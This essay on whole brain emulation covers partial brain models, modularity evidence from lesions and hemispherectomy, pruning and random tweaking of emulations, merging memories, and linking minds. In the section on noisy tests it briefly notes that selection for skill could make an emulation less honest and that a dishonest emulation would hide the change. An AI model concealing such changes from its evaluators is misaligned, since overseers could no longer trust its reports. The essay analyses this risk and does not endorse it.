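The danger described in the essay comes mostly from parts that can learn and work out new things, which a wiring map may not provide. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Steven Byrnes (2023) theorises that the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits for such things as hunger and social instincts. A map of the connections in an adult's cortex would mainly record what the cortex has learned, much as the numbers in a trained AI system do, and would give only indirect information about how it learned. A map of the hypothalamus should be far more helpful, because what its circuits do depends much more on their particular wiring, though researchers would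 still need experiments to interpret it.

One reader of the essay took the argument further, arguing that a complete map of the cortex would add little to what we know about how it learns, because thousands of studies have already examined its cells and typical circuits in detail. The reader also argued that a copy of what an animal already knows would not be very valuable, because language models are very good at applying existing knowledge.

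This is a good reason to doubt that connectomes alone will produce powerful parts. The essay's author is less sure, and does not know whether a map alone would help AI companies, but thinks that publishing one would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build. The author leans only slightly toward thinking that mapping projects do more good than harm. But the essay is mainly about projects that aim at a whole emulation. These projects must eventually find the learning mechanisms, which might be useful long before the emulation was finished. If the cortex learns in much the same way throughout, as Byrnes believes, a good model of how one patch learns could apply to most of it.

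Byrnes disagrees with the essay's author about how risky it is to map the brain's wiring, but agrees that a hybrid would probably arrive before a whole emulation. He describes a possible period when researchers understand most of how the brain learns and use artificial components for the rest. They could then build a general AI that works like a brain, but could not yet copy a particular person's brain.

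### Would a part be worth anything?

Even a perfect model of one neuron couldn't do a person's job. The essay's author argues that a whole emulation will be difficult because deleting certain cell types, circuits or regions from a brain would, in many cases, do serious damage. This counts against the claim that parts will be useful early, because if a mind needs nearly all of its components, a copy that lacks several may be worth very little. That claim then depends on other people being able to train replacements for the missing components, which nobody has shown to be possible for anything as complex as reasoning.

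The author is also doubtful about emulations that cannot learn. A copy that stayed human for only one minute would be about as useful as a modern language model, "and we already have those". A reader asked how long each copy would need to last for a large organisation of them to "save the world" in five years. The author was very sceptical of two minutes and somewhat less so of half an hour. Five or ten hours seemed just about plausible, though perhaps hundreds or thousands of times less efficient than employing people, and a month was probably enough. These are guesses, but they suggest that most of the value would come late, once copies can last for at least several hours.

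AI systems that engineers design from scratch may further limit the value of brain parts. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with these systems at intellectual work. This would include distilled emulations, which are smaller models trained to reproduce what an emulation does. If so, parts will sell mainly where buyers need something that works like a brain, as in neuroscience, or in medicine, where a chatbot cannot replace damaged hippocampal tissue.

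Investors are nevertheless paying for ideas from the brain. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company, valued at $2.5 billion, that wants to build brain-inspired AI that uses much less power than today's language models. Flourish is looking for principles that engineers can reuse, which need not involve copying any tissue, and its investors are betting on future results. The essay's author acknowledges that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and says this is because neuroscience has not yet advanced far enough. That may be true, but the claim about powerful parts still has little history to support it.

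### Which parts would come first, and whose would they be?

The most likely early parts are models of sensory areas and of short connections between well-studied regions, because researchers can record their inputs and outputs. Crude versions already exist. Frozen copies of scanned pieces of cortex, with standard models for their cells, could follow. Good models of long-term learning would be much more valuable but will probably take longer. Models of the circuits behind human drives and emotions could come sooner if somebody paid to map those circuits.

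Most of these parts would not be specific to any one person. A model trained on many brains captures what they have in common, and fitting it to one person adjusts it to her, much as glasses are made to her prescription. The rules for how synapses change during learning should also be much the same in everyone. A scanned piece of cortex is more personal, because one person's life shaped its connections, which may hold traces of her skills and memories. But those traces formed in a particular brain and may mean nothing without the other regions that used them.

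## Can parts of a brain be removed or altered without understanding them?

The owner of a working emulation could try experiments that no surgeon can. She could delete a region, give the copy a day's work, and go back to the saved original if the copy failed. She could also make a random change and see what happened. She wouldn't need to know what the region does, as long as she could tell whether the copy got better or worse. Her chances of success depend largely on how modular brains are, and "modular" is used for at least three different properties.

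### What "modular" can mean

A region is specialised if it contributes much more to some abilities than to others. It is removable if the rest of the brain keeps working without it. It has an interface if it exchanges signals with the rest in a limited and regular way, so someone could connect a different part in its place.

Brain regions, like laptop parts, can be specialised, removable or replaceable without being all three. A laptop needs its specialised processor to work, but its camera can be removed. An external keyboard plugs into a standard socket, so the owner can swap it for another maker's. A specialised brain region may be impossible to remove safely, and a brain that survives the loss of a region may have no way to accept a substitute. Anyone hoping to connect parts of different people would need brains that can accept substitutes.

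### Tangled software or a few principles?

Rafal Smigrodzki and Hanson argued in 2016 about whether anyone could build a generic brain, and they also disagreed about modularity. Hanson had compared the brain to old software that survives only as machine code. Smigrodzki replied that machine code is not obviously modular but brains are, and he pointed to brain–machine interfaces, which record from a few hundred electrodes and use software to turn the signals into limb movements. These interfaces bypass the spinal cord, the cerebellum and other structures that normally help control movement, so he thought even crude equipment could divide a brain into useful parts. He thought engineers with access to every cell of an em (Hanson's word for an emulated person who can be copied and put to work) should do much better, and could keep the em's most important memories and attitudes while removing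 the clutter.

Hanson answered that one example doesn't make brains more modular than most software. Programmers often try to reorganise ageing programs to make them easy to change again, with limited success. No one knows whether the brain's many parts all use the same "language". In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expects ems to grow inflexible with experience and become uncompetitive within a few subjective centuries, but if Smigrodzki is right, engineers could make them flexible again.

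Hanson is right that the brain–machine interface is weak evidence. It reads signals on their way to the muscles, and engineers know what those signals are for. Nobody knows what most signals deeper in the brain mean. The hippocampal prosthesis is a better example, since its inputs and outputs are both inside the brain, but its designers have to fit it to each patient.

In *sciam blog article*, another thread from the same year, Smigrodzki (2016) limited his claim to part of the brain. He thought the cortex and parts of the basal ganglia, deep structures that help select actions, are highly modular and probably run a fairly uniform algorithm. He saw the midbrain and everything below it as tangled, with wiring that genes specify in detail. Steven Byrnes draws a similar division between learning systems and specialised circuits.

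Hanson accepted that large parts of the brain may be simple, but thought that small, complicated parts could still delay the whole project. His blog post *How Good 99% Brains?* (2016) suggests that the easiest quarter of the brain's volume might correspond to 1% or less of its lines of code. Researchers might then understand 99% of the volume and still be very far from a useful brain. Smigrodzki replied that the complicated lower parts handle things like the gut, and that intelligence doesn't depend on them.

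This reply underrates the lower brain. The brainstem keeps people awake, and a small injury there can put someone in a coma. Anyone who wanted a working em would have to leave these circuits alone or understand them well. Evidence from the cortex is more favourable to Smigrodzki.

### When one region is damaged

Injuries and operations are good evidence that brain regions are specialised. Surgeons sometimes treat epilepsy by removing part of a temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. According to *Memory network plasticity after temporal lobe resection*, patients who had the operation on the left became worse at recognising words, and those who had it on the right became worse at recognising faces. Neither group improved significantly between the first and second follow-up tests.

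People can lead demanding lives with some of these losses. *Residual fMRI sensitivity for identity changes in acquired prosopagnosia* describes a 24-year-old woman who had trouble recognising faces after surgeons removed her right amygdala and hippocampus. She was attending university, identified people by their voices, and used verbal strategies to study because her visual memory was poor. The tissue she lost would count as removable for many jobs, though not for portrait painting.

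The boundaries between functions are not always clear, however. Reading depends mainly on the left hemisphere, but *Systematic evaluation of high-level visual deficits and lesions* reports on six stroke patients who had trouble with words but not with faces or objects. Three of them had damage only in the right hemisphere, and their problems were milder than those of patients with left-sided damage. In *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection*, children who had lost tissue from visual areas on one side had difficulty with faces and objects but not, as a group, with words. The paper suggests that recognizing faces and objects normally relies on both hemispheres. An engineer who deleted one region and saw only a mild loss might therefore conclude that it hardly mattered, even though the matching region in the other hemisphere was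 doing much of the same work.

### Life with one hemisphere

Surgeons can also remove far larger parts of the brain. In a hemispherectomy, they take out most of one cerebral hemisphere, usually from a child whose epilepsy drugs can't control. In a hemispherotomy, they disconnect the hemisphere and leave much of it in place. They know which side is diseased, but they don't need to know how its circuits work.

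*Determinants of Functional Outcome after Pediatric Hemispherotomy* (Ramantani, Cserpan and colleagues, 2023) reports on 455 children from five epilepsy centres, followed up on average about five years after surgery. Three-quarters no longer had seizures, 77% could walk unaided and 68% could speak, but only 8% could deliberately grasp something with the hand on the side opposite the operation. Among children whose remaining hemisphere looked abnormal on a scan, only 55% could walk unaided and 43% could speak.

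Intelligence varies enormously after the operation. Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues (2004), in *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children*, found that it depended mostly on what had caused the epilepsy:

| Cause | Patients | Average age at surgery | Average IQ at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen syndrome, a disease that usually inflames one hemisphere | 37 | 9.2 | 73 |
| Cortical dysplasia, in which the cortex forms abnormally before birth | 27 | 4.6 | 37 |
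| Strokes or malformed blood vessels | 7 | 6.8 | 78 |

The operation usually changed these scores little. Of the 53 patients tested before and after, 34 had scores that changed by less than 15 points, 11 had larger drops and 8 had larger gains. Most of the impairment was present before surgery because the disease had already damaged the brain.

Which side is removed also matters, especially for language. *Global Neurocognitive Outcomes and Daily Living Skills after Pediatric Hemispherectomy* (Paul, 2026), a preliminary analysis of 35 people, reports an average IQ of 81 after removal of the right hemisphere and 63 after removal of the left. The sample excluded people who could not speak and those with major malformations in the remaining hemisphere, so the averages for all patients are probably lower. Even so, children can recover much of the language they lose. *Language after Hemispherotomy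 in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) describes six children in Paris who, between the ages of four and eight, lost the hemisphere that handled most of their language. Their understanding of speech returned to normal over three to eight years, but they remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words and producing sentences.

A few people do very well after losing all or most of a hemisphere. The three adults with right hemispherectomies in *Reorganization of the Social Brain* had an average IQ of 94, and all had finished high school. *Case Report* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a high-functioning man who lost most of a hemisphere in middle age, after a stroke. But researchers chose these people partly because they could take part in demanding studies. In a broader follow-up of people who had hemispherectomies as children, only 5 of the 24 who were over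 18 by then had paid jobs.

A person can live, walk and often talk with half the cortex removed, but it is much less clear that a healthy adult could lose half and still do the same job. The two hemispheres contain many of the same kinds of region, so removing one hemisphere usually leaves one of each, whereas losing the hippocampus on both sides severely damages memory. In many patients, functions had also been shifting to the healthy side for years before the surgery, and relearning continued afterwards. *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys* notes that recovery is greater when the loss comes early in life. A frozen emulation cannot learn, so it would not recover in this way.

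The half of the brain that surgeons disconnect keeps its blood supply, so its cells survive. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* finds organised activity there, but at a lower level of consciousness than in the connected half. Even half a brain doesn't seem to work as a smaller normal mind when it is cut off from the regions it usually works with.

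### Can cortex take on new work?

If one patch of cortex could do another's job, removing a patch would do less harm and a substitute would be easier to connect. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues reported rerouting signals from the eyes of young ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. Its neurons came to respond to edges at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. The ferrets could see with this rewired cortex, though less well than with normal visual cortex. Brain scans also show that some blind people who navigate by making clicks and listening to the echoes process the echoes partly in areas that sighted people use for vision.

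These results bear on an old dispute. One view, associated with the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, is that much of the mind's machinery is innate and that each part evolved to solve a particular kind of problem. The rival view is that a general learning system builds nearly everything, starting from a rough layout, a reward system and a few simple innate circuits.

Supporters of evolved modules point out that the same regions do the same work in almost everyone, and often in other species. They also argue that if cortex were general, damage to one area wouldn't sometimes leave people unable to recognise faces for life. Their opponents reply that a function's location may follow from wiring, since the visual cortex is where signals from the eyes arrive, and that damage to a region destroys what it had learned. Both views predict that an adult's brain will have specialised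 regions, so lesions can't show which is right. The ferret experiments are better evidence, and they count against a strong version of evolved modules in the cortex, but they aren't evidence about the brainstem.

Even if cortex were fully general, a replacement patch would have to learn before it was useful. The ferret's cortex accepted a new kind of signal because it was young and had time to learn to use it. An adult's auditory cortex has spent decades adjusting to signals from the rest of that person's brain. If an engineer replaced it with fresh cortex, the em would be unable to understand speech until the new patch had learned, which would require accurate update rules and perhaps the greater flexibility of an infant's brain.

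### Distributed control in the fly

In flies, researchers can look for modules directly in the wiring. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, mapped the brain and nerve cord of one female fly, with about 160,000 neurons. To estimate how much one neuron influences another, they used a simple model in which each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of its inputs. Each connection is weighted by the share of the receiving neuron's synapses it supplies. In the model, they fed a steady signal into a chosen neuron, let the activity settle, and measured the response of every other neuron, which gave them about 24 billion influence scores.

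For most neurons that drive muscles, hormones or internal organs, the strongest influence comes from sensors in the same part of the body. Throat muscles, for example, respond mainly to sensors in the throat, and their movements affect those sensors. Longer connections link these local loops, and the team grouped the neurons that run between the brain and nerve cord into clusters associated with walking, feeding, escape and other behaviours. Some clusters seem able to override others, so an escaping fly can stop holding its posture.

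A fly's mushroom body and central complex, which are important for learning and navigation, have little influence on its muscles. Bates and colleagues propose that these areas supervise some behaviours and that many others can continue without them. Earlier experiments support this, since disrupting these areas had only limited effects. If the proposal is right, much of a fly's higher circuitry could be removed, at least when the fly doesn't need to learn or navigate.

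The map gives less support to the idea of a clean interface. It shows 1,316 neurons running down from the brain, more than the 1,031 that drive muscles and organs, and another 1,849 running up. Simple commands such as "walk" or "turn left" would need only a few fibres. Many of the neurons carry slightly different versions of the same pattern, and some serve more than one purpose. One, for example, is positioned both to increase the power of the wings and to release a hormone that frees stored energy. Most of the large networks that the team identified include neurons from both brain and cord, so cutting the nervous system at the neck would divide them.

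These are predictions from wiring. The influence scores ignore whether a connection excites or inhibits, and Bates and colleagues write that they are "no substitute for experiments". Researchers already knew the functions of only 9% of the neurons running between the brain and cord, and the team inferred the rest. Co-author Rachel Wilson calls it a mystery how the cognitive regions affect behaviour so much through such weak connections (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*). An engineer who deleted whatever looked weakly connected could therefore remove something important. Wilson also leaves open whether human brains distribute control this way.

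### Cutting an em down to its job

*The Age of Em* assumes that complex brains will remain poorly understood, so Hanson expects that nobody will be able to reorganise ems usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks. In a later blog post, he is much more optimistic about deleting parts. He suggests that engineers could discard the modules an em doesn't need for its job, and that for many jobs they might cut 50% to 90% before performance suffered too much.

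He bases this on how evolution finds improvements. Single-celled organisms make many more enzymes than they need in any one environment, which gives evolution more combinations to try. In his toy example, four logic gates are enough to produce any of the desired relations between four inputs and four outputs, but evolution searches well only with a surplus, such as sixteen. Perhaps the human brain similarly has an oversized set of mental tools that it can combine in many ways. This would explain why people often find another way to do a task after an injury, and why a smaller volume of the brain is active once they have practised a task.

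The two positions are consistent on what an engineer has to understand. Reorganising a brain means knowing which new connections would work, whereas deleting parts takes only patience:

1. Save the em, then silence one small group of neurons in a copy.
2. Give the copy a varied sample of its normal work.
3. If it does as well as before, keep the deletion. Otherwise restore the group.
4. Repeat with another group, always starting from the latest successful version.

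Engineers would need to test each deletion on the latest version of the em, with earlier deletions already made, because brains contain backups. An em might survive losing either of two regions but not both, just as a person can lose either kidney but not both. If engineers tested each region separately on a complete brain and then deleted every region that seemed unnecessary, the em might stop working.

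Hanson's positions are less consistent on how modular brains are. In 2016 he told Smigrodzki that nobody knew brains to be any more modular than typical software, yet his later argument depends on brains having a large set of separable tools. He offers this as a possibility, so he may have become more open to the idea. The later argument is also in tension with his book, which works out em society by assuming that ems have recognisably human minds. As one reader of the post pointed out, an employer might delete whatever makes people compete for status or enjoy stories, and then there would be less reason to expect ems to behave like people.

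His upper figure seems optimistic. Hemispherectomy removes less than half the brain, and most patients end up with clear impairments. An engineer would have advantages over a surgeon, since she could start with a healthy brain, make thousands of small cuts, and undo any that failed. But testing an em on a day's work would check only the abilities it used that day. An accountant's em might lose the circuits she would need to notice an unusual fraud, and nobody would find out until one came up.

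### Changing a brain at random

An engineer who doesn't know how to improve a brain could copy it many times, change each copy slightly, test them all, and keep the best. The changes might alter single synapses or, more promisingly, a number that applies to a whole type of cell, such as how quickly it recovers after firing. The gene variant that affects dopamine and working memory is a natural example of such a change. Hanson's book assumes that about 1,000 useful tweaks will eventually exist.

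Random changes to a working brain will usually make it worse, but the best of many can still be an improvement. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the effects of the changes follow a bell curve, and that the average change makes the copy worse at its job by two standard deviations. (A standard deviation here measures how much the effects of the changes differ from one another.) Out of 1,000 altered copies, about 23 will be better than the original. The best of the 1,000 will typically be 3.2 standard deviations above the average, which makes it about 1.2 standard deviations better than the original. An engineer can then copy that one and repeat the process.

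The result depends heavily on the average harm. If it were four standard deviations instead of two, even the best of 1,000 changes would be worse than the original, and only about one change in 32,000 would help. Smaller changes probably do less harm, but they also offer smaller gains.

Brains tolerate a good deal of damage, which suggests that many small changes will do little harm. If Hanson is right about surplus tools, brains may be especially suited to this kind of search, in which case his book underestimates how far tweaking could go. An em that had lost its surplus would be harder to improve. But evolution changes genes, and each altered brain then grows and learns with the change in place. An engineer who altered an adult's emulation would be changing a brain that had already adjusted to the old settings, so surplus might help her much less than it helps evolution.

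### Noisy tests and side effects

So far, the illustration assumes that the engineer can measure each copy's ability perfectly. In practice, a copy might score well because it happened to get easy tasks. If she picks the top scorer out of 1,000, she is partly picking the luckiest. The table shows what happens to the same 1,000 copies as the random error in the test grows:

| Typical error in the test (standard deviations) | How much better the winner appears | How much better it is, on average |
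|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 0.6 worse |

The winner looks most impressive under the noisiest test, but it is on average worse than the original. Once the error exceeds about 1.3 standard deviations, the engineer would do better to leave the em alone. She can reduce the error by testing for longer, and four independent tests of equal length halve it. Unlike a human subject, a copy can start every test from the same saved state, with no memory of the last one.

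Longer tests cost more, though. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that running one emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, at up to about five times human speed. At the top speed, a 40-hour working week would take eight hours, so running 1,000 copies for a week of work each would cost $160 million to $640 million. The engineer could save money by first discarding the copies that had seizures or failed within minutes, but improvements in learning might take months to appear. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* also expects that experiments to test whether the whole thing works would be extremely expensive.

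Side effects are a more serious problem than noise, because selection improves only what the engineer tests. Suppose each random change also affects the em's honesty, independently of its skill and with the same average harm. The winner will be 1.2 standard deviations better at its job and, on average, 2 standard deviations less honest. Only about one change in 1,900 would improve both traits, so a batch of 1,000 would probably contain none. Only one in 85,000 would improve three such traits. Real side effects won't all be independent or this harmful, and the engineer could accept changes that leave honesty roughly as it was. But she would first have to think of testing honesty, and a dishonest em has a reason to hide the change. Knowing something about which circuits affect character would help her more than another thousand copies.

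### What happens to the copies that fail

In the illustration, 977 of the 1,000 copies come out worse than the original. If emulations can suffer, some of these copies might be in pain or terror, and a test of accounting skill might not reveal it. Hanson expects ems to see ending a short-lived copy as losing a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as death. That may answer the objection to switching off a failed copy, but it doesn't excuse any suffering she goes through beforehand.

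The original could agree to the experiment before she was copied. She might even be keen, particularly if she belonged to one of the groups described in Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. But altering the copy's brain can also change what she is willing to accept, and she might withdraw her consent as soon as she woke.

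Engineers could lower the risk by trying changes on emulated mice first, keeping the first human runs to a few seconds, and stopping any copy whose brain activity resembled severe pain, though they would need to know what severe pain looks like in a brain. Tests on mice could show that a change causes seizures, but not whether it makes a person despair. Somebody would eventually have to run an altered human copy long enough to ask her how she felt.

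## Can parts or memories from different emulations be joined?

When an engineer adds a part or memory from another em, the rest of the brain has not learned to interpret its signals, whereas the parts left after a deletion still exchange signals they already know how to interpret. How much this matters depends on what she is trying to join.

| Operation | Example | What the two sides have in common |
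|---|---|---|
| Transplanting a part | Giving an accountant a musician's auditory cortex | The rough layout of a human brain |
| Linking two whole minds | Connecting an economist and a physicist so that each can draw on what the other knows | The same layout, plus whatever they learn about each other's signals once connected |
| Merging copies | Combining two copies of the accountant after each has spent a day with different clients | Everything she knew at the moment of copying |

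### Each brain learns its own code

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that downloading knowledge from one brain to another seems infeasible. According to *SRG 4*, a discussion guide to that part of the book, his reason is that each brain represents concepts in its own way.

Suppose that thinking of a dog activates a few thousand neurons in Alice's temporal lobe. Bob has neurons that respond to dogs in roughly the same place, but which neurons these are depends on accidents in how his brain grew and on the dogs he has met. It isn't clear which of his neurons correspond to Alice's, and activating the ones in the same positions would probably not make him think of a dog.

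The large-scale layout differs much less from person to person. Scientific American reports that when people talk or share an experience, neurons in corresponding places in their brains fire at the same time. But these measurements average over enormous numbers of neurons, so they show that Alice and Bob use the same region, not that they use the same pattern within it. The code may differ most in the memory centres, the parts somebody would want to copy, since the wiring of these centres varies so much in flies.

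*Mind uploading and continuity* (2025) points out that a brain has no data port or addressable memory. Its network normally changes only through experience. A computer can copy a file because the file has a location, but a memory is probably spread over many synapses, most of which also help store other memories.

### A toy memory

A simple mathematical model of memory can illustrate when it makes sense to add one mind's learning to another's, though real brains are far more complicated.

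The memory has a layer of input neurons and a layer of output neurons, with an adjustable connection, or weight, between every input and every output. A cue *x* lists the input neurons' activities, and an output *y* lists the output neurons' activities. To associate *x* with *y*, the memory adds to each weight the product of the activities of the two neurons it connects, which is *y xᵀ* in matrix notation. To recall, it multiplies the weights by a cue. If every cue has length 1, the cue *x* recalls exactly *y*.

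Now suppose an engineer makes two copies of the accountant. Copy A learns to connect one client's face, *x*_A, with his name, *y*_A. Copy B does the same for another client, *x*_B and *y*_B. The engineer then adds both sets of changes to the original's weights. Leaving aside what the original already knew, the face of the first client now produces

*W x*_A = *y*_A + (*x*_A · *x*_B) *y*_B

The dot product *x*_A · *x*_B measures how much the two faces overlap in the accountant's code.

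- If the overlap is 0, she recalls the first client's name perfectly.
- If it is 0.5, she recalls the right name mixed with the wrong one at half strength. A brain could probably suppress the weaker answer.
- If it is 1, both copies met the same man. Perhaps he told one of them that he would sell his business and told the other that he wouldn't. The merged accountant recalls both answers equally strongly, with nothing to show which he gave last.

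Small overlaps can add up. If copy B learned 100 unrelated things, each with a cue that overlaps *x*_A by 0.1, the unwanted output has a length of about 0.1 × √100 = 1, which is as strong as the right answer. But in this toy memory, merging copies produces no more interference than one accountant would have if she had learned everything herself, because the sum is the same in any order.

A stranger's memories can be added arithmetically, but the result has no meaning because different brains can represent the same thing with different patterns. Suppose a client's face produces the pattern (1, 0) in Alice and (0, 1) in Bob. Bob knows the client's name, and an engineer adds the weight change that stores it to Alice's weights. When Alice sees the client, her pattern doesn't overlap with Bob's, so she recalls nothing. Later she sees something that does produce (0, 1) in her brain, perhaps a bus,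 and it triggers Bob's pattern for the name, which in Alice's brain could stand for a smell or for nothing at all.

### Merging copies that have diverged

Recent copies of one em don't have this problem, because every neuron in one copy has an exact counterpart in the other. But in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Carl Shulman, Hanson writes that once copies have adapted to different tasks, there may be "no easy way to merge their minds" into one that keeps all the adaptations. He gives no mechanism, though some are easy to find.

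Merging memories from different copies is difficult partly because learning depends on what the learner already knows. If an accountant meets two clients, what she learns from the second depends on what the first taught her. Suppose instead that copy A meets only the first client and copy B only the second. Copy B's synapses then change in ways that suit a brain without the first client's lessons, so adding the two copies' changes together won't necessarily produce the brain of someone who met both.

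Lessons that both copies learned cause a different problem. Say that mastering new tax software requires a synapse to strengthen from 1.0 to 1.3, and both copies master it. If the engineer adds the two changes, the synapse ends up at 1.6, which is too strong. If she averages them, she gets the correct 1.3 but also halves the changes from anything that only one copy learned. To do better, she would have to know which changes are the same lesson learned twice, and that requires some functional understanding.

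Corrective processes balance excitation and inhibition separately in each copy, so combining two balanced brains may produce an unbalanced one. After some weeks, the copies won't even have the same synapses.

This suggests that merging is easiest for copies that separated recently, but those copies also have the least to gain from it. Nobody has tried merging, since none of the fly emulations built so far can learn while running. With one that could, researchers could run a simple first test: teach one copy to avoid one smell and a second copy to avoid another, combine the changes in one emulation, and see whether it avoids both.

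The operators could also record everything that copy A saw, heard and felt, and play the recording to the original accountant, who would form her own memories of it in her own code. Each day of a copy's experience would take her a day of subjective time to replay, so she could not keep up with a thousand copies. She also could not change the recording where she would have said something different to the client, and she might learn different things from it than the copy had.

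### Sotala and Valpola's proposal

Most early writing on emulation assumed that copied minds would stay separate. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) consider the effects of connecting them. They call the result a coalesced mind, in which any stored information one mind can consciously access eventually becomes accessible to the others.

The main example is an economist whose mind is connected to a physicist's. Some phenomenon in economics may resemble one in physics, but only somebody who understands both fields deeply would notice. The two could explain their fields to each other, but they would first have to suspect that the explanation was worth the time. If they shared their knowledge directly, the resemblance might occur to them without any explanation.

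The most direct method is to join two brains as the two hemispheres of one brain are joined. Sotala and Valpola expect this to produce a single mind with access to both people's knowledge. They think a biological brain can support only one conscious focus of attention at a time, so the two people could no longer think about different things. If someone later cut the connection, the mind would split into two again, and each would lose access to the other's knowledge.

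They prefer to connect people through an exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex that works with the brain as closely as parts of the brain work with each other. An exocortex could keep two trains of thought from interfering with each other while both used the same memory. To share the memory, it would combine the synaptic changes from both. This is the same sum as in the toy memory, but it makes sense here because both trains of thought would have used the same synapses, and so the same code, from the start.

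The proposal depends on three assumptions:

1. Most or all of the cortex runs variations of one basic algorithm, so the builders would not have to study hundreds of different ones.
2. Scientists already have a fairly good idea of how the cortex produces attention, so the builders could make the exocortex take part in it.
3. The cortex can move knowledge from one area to another, so an exocortex could gradually take over some of the brain's work.

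Sotala and Valpola base the first assumption partly on the rewired-cortex experiments described earlier. They add that mice, which normally have two kinds of colour pigment, can use a third if they are born with the gene for it, and that people can learn to see through a device that turns pictures into touches on the tongue. This is good evidence that cortex can learn to use unfamiliar signals, but it does not show what the algorithm is, which a builder would need to know in some detail.

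The second assumption rests on a theory called biased competition. Each area of cortex receives signals that it could interpret in several ways, and the interpretations compete. Support from other areas helps determine which one wins, so areas all over the cortex tend to settle on the same object or event. According to the theory, an exocortex would join in if it followed the same rules and had enough connections with the cortex for each to influence which interpretation wins in the other. Simulations of the theory have reproduced many features of attention.

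The third assumption has the weakest support. In the best-known example of knowledge moving within the brain, memories form first in the hippocampus and later come to depend on the cortex. But those two structures evolved together and have been connected since before birth. Memories might also move from the brain into an artificial attachment, or they might stay where they are.

Sotala and Valpola argue, sensibly, that two sides with private codes would have to learn each other's. An area of cortex has to learn from experience what a signal from another area predicts. They expect this to take at least days, and more likely months or years. As a small example, they cite rats with electrodes in both the motor and the visual cortex, which learned to control the output of one from feedback delivered to the other.

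Once people had exocortices, they could also agree on a standard interface. Each person would learn it once, much as people learn a language, and could then connect to strangers straight away. Without it, each pair would have to learn to communicate separately, and a hundred people form 4,950 pairs. But a standard interface might lose some of what made the idea attractive, because a language carries only what the speaker chooses to put into it. The economist needed the physicist's knowledge to be available before either of them knew it was relevant, so the link would have to reach into the physicist's memory as well as carry messages.

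Joining two emulations doesn't require building any hardware. Sotala and Valpola point out that adding a connection between a neuron in one emulation and a neuron in another might be no different from adding one between two neurons in the same emulation. The software would make the connection instantly, but the connection would still have to be useful. If the two emulations were frozen, they could never learn what each other's signals meant.

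They also leave open whether people could share knowledge without sharing values. Two minds might join because both want to promote communism, then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. They might then want to separate, and nobody knows whether they could do so without serious damage.

### How many connections would two people need?

Sotala and Valpola put the number of fibres in the corpus callosum, which joins the brain's two hemispheres, at 200 to 250 million. They guess that joining two people's brains would take a similar order of magnitude of connections, and probably at least millions. For comparison, they cite a 96-electrode device that let a paralysed person control a robotic hand.

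Devices have improved since then. Neuralink's device, first implanted in a person in 2024, has 1,024 electrodes. In December 2025, a group led by engineers at Columbia University described a paper-thin chip with 65,536 electrodes, although it can record from only 1,024 at a time.

| Device | Electrodes | Callosal fibres for each electrode |
|---|---|---|
| The array that Sotala and Valpola cite, from 2006 | 96 | About 2 million |
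| Neuralink's implant | 1,024 | About 200,000 |
| The Columbia chip | 65,536 | About 3,000 |

Implants went from 96 electrodes in 2006 to 1,024 in 2024, doubling roughly every five years. At that rate, they would reach a million electrodes in the late 2070s. Two points are a poor basis for a trend, however, and the Columbia chip suggests that the next increases could come faster. An electrode is also cruder than a fibre, since it usually stimulates many neurons at once.

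Perhaps two people wouldn't need so many connections. The evidence comes from patients whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum to control severe epilepsy. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared three patients who had lost the whole corpus callosum with a man, BT, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre at the back.

In one test, an experimenter touched one of a blindfolded patient's fingers, and the patient had to indicate either that finger or the matching finger on the other hand. Sensation from each hand goes mainly to the opposite hemisphere, so answering with the other hand requires the hemispheres to share information. In another test, patients named objects held in the left hand, which also requires sharing because sensation from that hand goes mainly to the right hemisphere, while speech in all four patients depends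 on the left.

| Patient | Corpus callosum left | Correct with the same hand | Correct with the other hand | Named objects in the left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| NR | None | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ | None | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | None | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

TJ insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand, so the experimenters stopped that test after one object. Yet her left hand could point out every spot they touched on it. BT, however, seemed entirely normal. Bekir and colleagues had expected his hemispheres to share only visual information, since researchers associate the surviving fibres with vision. Brain scans were consistent with the tests. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found widespread coordination between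 the hemispheres in patients who had kept some fibres, and severe disruption in those who had kept none.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to join minds through a narrow link, but BT's link wasn't very narrow. The corpus callosum is about seven centimetres long, so if its fibres were evenly spread, BT would have kept about 30 million of them. That is more than half the 56 million that *Qualitative and quantitative analysis of the callosal projections* gives for a rhesus monkey's whole corpus callosum, and about 30,000 for every electrode in Neuralink's implant.

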